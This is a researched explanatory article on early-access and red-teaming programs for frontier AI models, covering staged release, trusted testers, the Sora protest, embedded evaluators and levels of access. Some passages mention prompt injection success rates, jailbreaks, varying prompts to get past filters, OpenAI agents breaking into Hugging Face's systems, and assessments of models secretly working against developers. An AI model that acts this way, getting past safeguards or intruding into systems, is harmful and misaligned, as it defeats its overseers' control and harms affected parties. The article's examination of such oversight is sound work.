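# Early access to frontier AI models: what trusted testers, red teams and research previews reveal and miss

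## What are early-access programs for AI models, and where did they come from?

An early-access program lets selected people use an AI model, or a new feature of one, before its developer releases it to everyone. In August 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic offered 1,000 of its subscribers a browser extension that let its model Claude click buttons and fill in forms for them. These testers were on a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

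Anthropic had already tested the extension in-house against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the model will obey them. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic explained that it still wanted outside testers because internal tests cannot reproduce the range of requests people make or sites they visit. But it asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them not to use the extension on financial, legal or medical sites. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the pilot could show rather little about the places where a successful attack would do the most harm.

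Hundreds of millions of people may end up using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The developer has to decide on its release with evidence from a few dozen experts or a few thousand customers, whom it did not pick at random. Every early-access program therefore raises the question of what such a group can show and what it will miss.

### Kinds of program

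The terms for these programs are imprecise. Anthropic's announcement uses "research preview", "limited preview" and "trusted testers" for the same pilot. A trusted tester is a person or organisation that the developer has selected to use an unreleased model and comment on it, which could describe almost anyone in this field. Sorting programs by who takes part and what the developer asks of them is more useful.

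| Kind | Who takes part | What the developer asks of them | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Outside specialists, chosen for their field or their skill at attack | Try to make the model fail, and write up each failure | Usually afterwards, from the developer's own report |
| Early access for safety researchers | Academics and research groups | Pursue a research question and share the results | Often, since the researchers hope to publish |
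| Customer early access | Companies that build products on the model | Try it on their own work and report problems | Often only at launch |
| Creator or consumer alpha test | Artists, enthusiasts | Use it freely and say what they think | Usually, through the work they share |
| Limited preview | People from a waitlist, a set number of invited users, or approved organisations | Use it more or less normally, within stated limits | Yes, though most people cannot join |
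| Public research preview | Anyone who signs up | Use it normally; comments are welcome | Yes |

Red teaming, the first row, means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm to find its flaws. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to do this since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outsiders: they discover new risks, they find ways round existing protections, they know things the company's staff do not, and their independence makes the results easier to trust. The company chooses people according to the risks it is worried about. For the language model GPT-4, it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously, while for the image generator DALL·E 3, experience with misinformation and with bias in pictures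 mattered more.

The categories overlap in practice, and a single model can pass through several of them in a few months. The last row is unusual because it hardly restricts access. ChatGPT began this way in November 2022, open to the public but labelled as unfinished.

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from some point in its training; testers often work with one, and it may differ from the version the public gets. A *safeguard* is anything the developer adds to prevent harmful use or output, such as training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, or monitoring accounts. Red teamers may get a checkpoint with all, some or none of its safeguards. A *system card* is the developer's report on its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards; OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), for instance, covers outside red teaming, evaluations of the main risks and the measures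 taken against them. An *A/B test* gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results. It differs from everything in the table because users are chosen at random, rather than picked by the developer or by themselves.

### Government tests and permanent tiers

Government institutes also examine models before release, which is easy to confuse with early access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) separate who gets access to a model (government institutes, trusted auditors, researchers, the public) from what they get, which ranges from a chat window to a downloadable copy. People discussing access tend to merge the two questions. Kembery and Reed also observe that OpenAI's safety framework included restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust.

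An institute and a trusted tester may well use the same chat window, but a public body sets the questions and receives the answers in the institute's case, while the developer does so in the tester's. A preview can involve the government without being an official test. For example, OpenAI ran its own preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*).

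Lasting access tiers also differ in that they need not lead to general release. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, through a tier for authorised security work. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes a planned expansion to all approved customers of that tier but does not mention the public. However, a restricted release can both limit access and test a model. Google limited initial access to its Gemini 4 Carbon model while it evaluated safeguards and gathered comments from the first users, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*.

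### From beta tests to GPT-2

Software companies ran programs like these long before anyone applied them to AI. Typically, a company's own staff try an unfinished product in an alpha test, and outsiders run a nearly finished version on their own machines in a beta test. Companies used beta tests because they couldn't reproduce every combination of hardware and user habits themselves. Anthropic made much the same argument for its browser pilot.

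The analogy with software testing fits language models less well. Someone testing a word processor knows roughly what it should do, so they can recognize a fault when it does something else. There is no complete list of what a general-purpose model should do, and one that works perfectly can still help somebody write spam. Developers therefore had to ask what people would do with a model, as well as whether it worked.

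In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training; models with more parameters generally wrote more fluently. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared misleading news articles, impersonation and automated abuse, and would publish only a much smaller version for the time being. By May it was calling this policy *staged release*, which meant putting out a family of models gradually so that people had time to assess each one before the next arrived.

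OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the first three.) It also shared the larger versions privately with research partners during this period. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The standard contract required partners to send an update every four weeks and to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The contract kept OpenAI's liability narrow but put no limit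 on the partner's.

Cornell researchers surveyed people on whether they believed the model's output. Participants gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. This is about the most direct link between an outside finding and a release decision in the early history of these programs.

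The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI worked on detecting GPT-2's output. A simple classifier identified 88% of samples correctly when the text came from the smallest model but only 74% when it came from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector later reached about 95% on the largest model, which OpenAI still thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also tested the model for bias and found, among other things, that it strongly associated the word "criminal" with men.

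OpenAI also monitored public forums for actual misuse of GPT-2. It found people talking about misusing the model, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that amateurs on open forums are easy to see, while a capable state or criminal group would leave little trace there. The finding is therefore decent evidence about amateurs but close to none about more capable groups.

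Staged release also relied on the assumption that a small model is a fair guide to a larger one. This held reasonably well for the credibility of the output, but less well for detecting it, which grew harder with model size. The partners did have the large model, but they were a handful of research groups working under contract.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model annoyed many AI researchers, and two Brown University graduate students replicated the model in August 2019, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. By November, larger language models existed. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give other developers a full example of one, which suggests that withholding the model no longer offered much protection by then.

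### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI could not undo any stage of GPT-2's release, because anyone who downloads a model can keep it. The company hosted its next big releases on its own servers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a scale from fully closed to fully open systems and notes that a developer who hosts a model can track how people use it and withdraw access. Hosting made the modern preview possible, although it did not guarantee control. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

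OpenAI gave vetted developers and companies access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and let them use it commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. But before releasing DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to red-team it. One of their main recommendations was to restrict the first release to trusted users, which OpenAI did. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) put the initial group at about 400 people, made up of employees, board members, academics and creatives.

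By 18 May these early users had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. Taken at face value, these figures amount to fewer than two confirmed violations per 10,000 such images.

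That rate would be a poor forecast for a million strangers, however, because OpenAI had chosen the first users for their trustworthiness, asked them not to share realistic images containing faces, and closed the accounts of those who broke the rules. The figure also excludes images that nobody downloaded or shared.

On 20 July, OpenAI turned the preview into a beta and started inviting one million people from the waitlist (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). In September it dropped the waitlist. By then, OpenAI counted more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). At 1,000 new users a week, reaching 1.5 million would have taken nearly 29 years. The public was now making as many images in a day and a half as the early users had made in the whole first phase.

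### Four purposes that pull apart

The DALL·E 2 preview served four purposes, though they are hard to tell apart in the company's announcements.

One purpose of early access is to learn about the model. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a limited group of users teaches researchers about problems they could not have predicted. During the preview, artists' comments led OpenAI to add a tool for extending a picture beyond its edges. Images that early users flagged also informed a change that made pictures of people more varied when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender.

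Another purpose is to limit harm while the developer is still learning, which was the purpose of the rule about faces. A third is to ration computing capacity, since every picture or answer uses processor time and a developer may be unable to serve everyone who asks. OpenAI did not publicly attribute DALL·E 2's waitlist to a shortage of capacity, but it metered use of the beta with monthly credits and later wrote that charging for use had enabled it to take on more than a million people.

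The fourth is publicity. OpenAI showcased users' pictures on an Instagram account during the preview. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* recounts how its writer saw DALL·E images fill his Twitter feed for weeks, mused in public about what he might do with the system, and received an invitation from someone at the company. Brundage acknowledged that competition mattered too, and that some researchers wanted the system released because others were catching up.

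A group that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another. A developer wants careful people with something to lose if it is trying to keep harm low, but it needs people who will try to misuse the model, or at least some who are careless, to learn about misuse. Red teamers partly meet this need by imitating bad actors, but they can only imitate attacks that someone has thought of.

Rationing is easier to combine with learning, at least in principle, because a lottery among everyone on the waitlist saves as much capacity as a hand-picked list of the same length and gives a better sample, though only of people keen enough to sign up. Limits on how much each person can use the model also affect what is learned. DALL·E's beta gave users 15 free credits a month after the first month, which probably discouraged them from trying dozens of variations on a prompt, one of the ways people get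 past a filter.

Publicity is the hardest aim of early access to reconcile with the others, because it favours testers with an audience and pictures worth showing. Vice reported that OpenAI normally kept tight control over which results DALL·E testers could share, so outsiders judged the system from selected results by selected testers. Publicity also creates demand that other companies can meet while people are still on the waitlist. OpenAI warned in its document on DALL·E 2's risks that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in similar technology. VentureBeat noted that when OpenAI opened DALL·E to the public in September, Midjourney's image generator had been in open beta since July and Stable Diffusion had been out since August.

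## Who gets early access, and on what terms?

Developers usually choose early testers from people who volunteer, which excludes anyone who never hears of the program. The terms of access can narrow the group further, since some people will not work unpaid or sign away the right to discuss what they saw.

### Routes into a program

OpenAI used to recruit outside experts separately for each major release. OpenAI (2023) then invited applications to a standing group, the Red Teaming Network, which it could call on at any stage of a model's development. It listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and child safety to steganography (the craft of hiding messages), and did not require experience with AI. It wanted expertise in a relevant field, a passion for making AI safer, no conflicts of interest, fluency in more than one language, and a spread of backgrounds and countries. Members could give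 as little as five hours a year. Joining did not guarantee work, because OpenAI would choose members for each project.

Most of these criteria should widen the group of testers. Asking for a passion for AI safety is stranger, because it discourages people who find the subject dull or overblown, and many of a model's eventual users must feel that way.

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers already working on safety or security to apply to study its next frontier models, with a deadline of 10 January 2025. It suggested that they build new evaluations, meaning repeatable tests of what a model can or will do, or stage controlled demonstrations of serious harm. For the demonstrations, it encouraged scenarios that were impossible with models already in wide use. That is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but it probably put researchers who wanted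 to check whether an old problem had returned at a disadvantage. OpenAI said this separate route would not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming.

In June 2026 Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for Gemini, announced on X that the Gemini App Trusted Tester Program had a limited number of places for "power users". According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, applicants fill in a form with their name, region, age and profession, how often they use AI tools, and their experience with rival assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google did not announce how many people it would accept.

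Google could use the region, age and profession it has on file to choose testers who resemble its users in those respects, or to give some testers' comments more weight to correct an imbalance. But because it asked for power users, the group can't resemble its users in how they use the product, which may matter more. Someone who compares three assistants every day will notice different things from someone who opens Gemini once a week to rewrite an email.

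In a prize contest, the developer selects findings rather than testers. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes one in which OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for flaws in two models that anyone could already download, so this was not early access. The organisers wanted vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, but Weedon found it unclear which ones OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Entrants had little reason to report a known problem that remained.

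### What developers disclose about their testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing people for their research or experience in these areas had tilted the group towards those with advanced education or careers in industry. The experts also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI thought the group's makeup had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and how they probed the model on politics and values. It also thought its way of finding people was likely to favour the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

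The last of these admissions is the most troubling. A company that notices it has no testers from Brazil can recruit some, but it will have a much harder time recruiting for a risk that nobody in its circle has thought of, because it has no field or job title to search for.

The group for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, was broader. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. This was a real improvement, though the totals may overstate it. Many of the languages probably had only one or two speakers, and having a background in a country does not necessarily mean living there. The totals also cover every stage of testing, from the earliest versions, which 10 people tested, to the final candidates, which 65 tested, so they do not show how many languages testers tried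 on the final candidates.

OpenAI has described other outside testing of its newer models by naming the organisations involved. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in connection with tests of models such as o3. The outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise lists the GPT-5 assessments by subject and organisation. For instance, METR's test measured how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio's covered virology. OpenAI also invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own, but did not give the panel's size there.

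Outsiders can look up the track record of a named organisation, but not of 50 anonymous experts. Even so, readers can't tell from a name whether anyone tested the model in Hindi or how many people did the work. Outside assessment also hasn't become routine for every risk. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological dangers of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model.

### Confidentiality, pay and the right to publish

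Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network work under a non-disclosure agreement that can last indefinitely. They can still publish their own research, and OpenAI has published many red-team findings. OpenAI's contracts with the organisations that assess its models are more detailed, and it released excerpts from some of them in 2025. An assessor may use the work in academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the outputs of any version of a model that the public cannot use on the day of publication.

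Suppose an assessor finds a flaw in a checkpoint, and OpenAI then releases a later version in which the flaw is gone or only harder to trigger. Under one of the excerpts, researchers may publish results from the released version but need permission to publish the earlier result. Without the earlier result, readers cannot compare the two to see whether the repair worked. The same excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may have few users by then.

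OpenAI had less power over its partners in 2019, when the contract for GPT-2 let it block publication only on safety grounds. It now says it reviews manuscripts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though a developer and an assessor can honestly disagree about whether a result is accurate. Still, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published assessments after such a review. Outsiders cannot easily learn how often OpenAI has asked for changes, because the same contracts bind the people who would know.

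These clauses limit what the public hears. It is less clear whether they also change what testers tell the developer. They could even make testers more candid, since people are often blunter in a private report than in a public one.

OpenAI pays members of the Network for each project, and it offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, regardless of what they find. The people who tried Anthropic's browser extension, by contrast, were paying the company at least $100 a month. Paid testers may feel some loyalty to the client, while unpaid testers may put in less effort or may be limited to people who can afford to work for nothing. OpenAI's contracts and announcements contain no comparison of paid and unpaid testers that would show whether payment has these effects.

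METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its list of past assessments labels those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The assessments done without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Nobody can test a closed model before release without the developer's consent, so even unpaid assessors depend on developers for access.

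Individual testers have a similar reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which decides whom to invite to the next project. This might lead some testers to soften their reports. It might also lead some to exaggerate, because a red teamer who finds nothing gives the company little reason to invite them back. OpenAI did promise to emphasise new perspectives in later rounds, which would weaken both temptations by making repeat invitations less likely, but the company would lose experienced testers.

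Early access also has commercial value. Ahmad and colleagues warn that it gives red teamers with their own research interests or businesses a head start. They present this as a problem of fairness, but it could also affect what testers report. A company that has spent weeks building a product on an unreleased model wants the launch to go ahead, and may hope to be named in the announcement. It therefore has less reason to report a bug that might delay the release than one that breaks its own product.

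Ahmad and colleagues also point out that red teaming can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and look at disturbing material. They recommend fair pay, mental health support and informed consent, and are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. If the strain makes those testers stop early, the results can suffer too. The developer loses the people most likely to recognise certain kinds of abuse, and may wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that the model is free of those problems.

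### The Sora protest

A dispute over terms like these became public in November 2024. OpenAI had demonstrated Sora, a model that generates video from text, that February. It had since given early access to a group of artists, about 300 by their own count, but not to the public. On 26 November, some of the artists put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could use Sora.

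In an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised them roles as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but that they now believed it wanted them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. They wrote that hundreds of people were finding bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, for compensation the artists considered trivial compared with the publicity OpenAI was getting. They also objected that OpenAI's staff had to approve every video before an artist could share it.

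The artists were not against using AI in art, and they remarked that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had been. Because of this selection effect, the program could collect the views of artists who were open to the technology and then fell out with the company, but it had little chance of hearing from artists who rejected the technology from the start.

The leak gave the public access to Sora but did not release the model itself. The developer Tibor Blaho examined the code and found that it sent visitors' requests to OpenAI's own servers using fixed login credentials, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Visitors could make clips of up to 10 seconds, probably with a faster "turbo" version of the model. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, noted that losing the model itself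 would have been far more damaging. OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours by switching off access for all the artists in the program. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, who adds that the protesters had knowingly given up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI projects.

OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped it prioritize features and safeguards. A spokesperson said participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and the company would keep supporting artists with free access, grants and events. OpenAI also said artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves during development.

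This answered a complaint about being compelled, which the artists had not really made. The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts of pay. OpenAI saw free access as a benefit to the artists, while the protesters thought OpenAI was benefiting from their time, and both views can be right.

The accounts of approval are harder to reconcile, since a duty to keep details confidential sounds much milder than a duty to submit every video. The contracts OpenAI disclosed a year later may explain the difference, because they treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. If the artists had signed something similar, a rule about confidential details would have covered every video they made.

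TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported a claim that OpenAI forced testers to share only positive feedback, but the protesters' letter does not say this. The artists complained about control over what they could show the public, and they could presumably still criticize Sora to OpenAI in private. The protest is therefore fair evidence that outsiders saw a filtered selection of Sora's output before its release, but not that OpenAI received filtered criticism.

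The protest also doesn't show what the other artists thought. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to 'AI Overlords' and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* reported that 16 people wrote the letter, about 5% of the program's participants. Some of the rest may have been happy with the program. Others may have kept quiet because they wanted to keep using Sora, though everyone lost access at least for a time. Even the protesters declined to answer when Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions, and referred the reporter back to their letter.

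OpenAI says participation is voluntary, which limits what anyone can learn from the program. If nobody has to use the tool or comment on it, the comments come from artists who liked it enough to keep using it or disliked it enough to complain. Someone who tried it twice and got bored gives almost no feedback, although boredom may be a very common reaction once a product is released to the public.

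### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluation organisations obtained much better terms in 2026, after a bad summer for the developers. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate, but at first gave them only two days on site, later extended to six in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

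In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outsiders "employee-like access". Such evaluators can test an unreleased model and examine how the company trains and monitors it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. Anthropic withholds those details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains.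 For confidentiality, the team also keeps its work from other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on something else.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on removing information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR had already done a similar review in October 2025, when it read both the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and concluded that the cuts were justified on balance (METR, 2025). That review gave readers of the public version an outside check on cuts they could not inspect themselves.

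These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in it. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission, though they see less. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. A report with no bad news therefore deserves more weight from METR than from a lowest-tier evaluator, even if both are equally competent.

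OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, each with a different assignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Other terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the companies' announcements at length.

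| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
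| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

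OpenAI can ask all four to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable when a report describes a weakness the company has not yet fixed. It can still do damage if the model's release is a few weeks away, because the public might not see the findings until after the decision they were relevant to.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut the evidence behind a conclusion, but it has agreed not to ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a cut affects its conclusions. A more unusual rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could not publish this until it found independent proof or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the assessment.

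Apollo may never hear the engineer's story. OpenAI approves in advance which employees its evaluators can talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that outside researchers discover their blind spots by talking to employees. She also complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

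This control over conversations is probably a more serious restriction than the cuts, because the evaluator can point to the gap a cut leaves, but nothing in the report shows that a conversation never took place.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, argue that this arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They have their own dispute with the company, but thezvi makes a related point that does not depend on who was right: employees who saw the firings may hesitate to talk to an evaluator, approved or not. This effect is plausible, but the assessments had barely begun when the critics wrote.

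OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. However, Goodfire also helps OpenAI debug its training runs, so it is partly assessing work it contributed to.

METR is the only evaluator working inside both developers, and its assignment at Anthropic is broader. There it can report on risks, incidents and safety practices in general. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, although METR can set its own priorities within that run, and a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement about scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. If METR reports fewer problems at OpenAI than at Anthropic, that may reflect the narrower scope of its work more than better behavior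 by OpenAI's models.

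## What do testers use, for how long, and where do their findings go?

After choosing its testers, a developer has to decide what they should look for, which version of the model they will use and what will happen to their reports. These decisions get less attention than the testers' credentials but can matter as much. A virologist who spends three days with a heavily filtered model may learn less about its knowledge of viruses than a student who spends a month with an unfiltered one.

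### The steps of a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues use the word "campaign" for a round of red teaming on one model or one kind of risk. OpenAI starts a campaign by asking whom the model might harm, and who or what would cause the harm. Its staff choose the first topics based on early results and where they expect the new model to be more capable. They then recruit outside testers to suit those topics, and the testers can refine the list or add to it.

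Testers start with broad questions, which for medicine and law include whether the model has become more overconfident and whether it invents more citations. For bias, OpenAI asks what could go wrong if someone used the model to decide on job applications or loans. Some testers get little more than this and explore freely, while others get fixed topics, a description of the attacker to imagine and a set format for their results. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the campaign for its o1 models covered jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), real-world attack planning, natural science and AI research.

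The interface also affects what people find. A tester using an API, which connects a model to other software, can automatically send thousands of variations on a prompt. The ordinary app is slower but closer to what users will experience. OpenAI has given testers a tool that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a model refuses a request four times and grants it the fifth.

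Testers then write up each finding, usually in a format that OpenAI specifies. A typical report contains the prompt, the model's output, a category, and a severity rating with some explanation. This works well for a failure that fits in one exchange, but a tester who felt that the model had become subtly more flattering over an afternoon would have trouble reporting it this way. Ahmad and colleagues expect that the format will have to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools.

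OpenAI's staff next check whether a company policy covers each example and, if so, whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave. For instance, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This raised worries about fraud, and it was also a fault in a product that was supposed to use only preset voices. When testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company decides.

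The company's view also prevails in the release decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation informed by an internal report on safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. Red teamers have no vote in this process, and their warnings don't prevent leaders from releasing a model. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

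### Four levels of access

A finding means little unless one knows which version of the model produced it. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| What testers use | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What the model might do if every protection failed | How the product will behave, and often the model's full ability, since a model at this stage is hard to use |
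| A model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Whether the model refuses, and what its later training has added | Whether filters would stop what the model lets through |
| A model with both its own safeguards and filters around it | Whether someone can get past the combination | Whether the company would notice repeated abuse and close the account |
| The released product | How all the protections work together | Anything in time to warn the first users |

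If a tester gets usable instructions for making a toxin from a model without safeguards, this shows that only safeguards can keep those instructions from users, but not that any user will ever see them. If the model has filters in place, the same answer is close to direct evidence of a fault in the product. A refusal from the finished product is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answer or a safeguard may have blocked it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

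OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. One of the company's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how for making a biological threat, and OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored below the baseline, at 63%, if refusals counted as wrong answers, and above it, at 90%, if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper limit.

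OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, several versions of Astra. SecureBio looked for dangerous abilities in a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to assist without refusing. It also tested a version with safeguards to see what users would get. That version refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95% of the harmless ones.

Evaluators who have only the released product can struggle to know which model they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened every prompt and either refused the ones it flagged or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who didn't notice the switch would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5. Anthropic describes the next generation, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, as the same model,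 with stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In those fields, evaluators can learn little about how one will respond by testing the other.

### GPT-4o's four phases

OpenAI gave red teamers access to GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first, 10 people tested early checkpoints that could take in and produce both speech and text, in conversations limited to one prompt and one reply. The second phase had 30 people and introduced images, early safeguards and longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards on newer checkpoints, including some release candidates. In the fourth, 65 people used the final candidates in the iPhone app and talked to them in real time.

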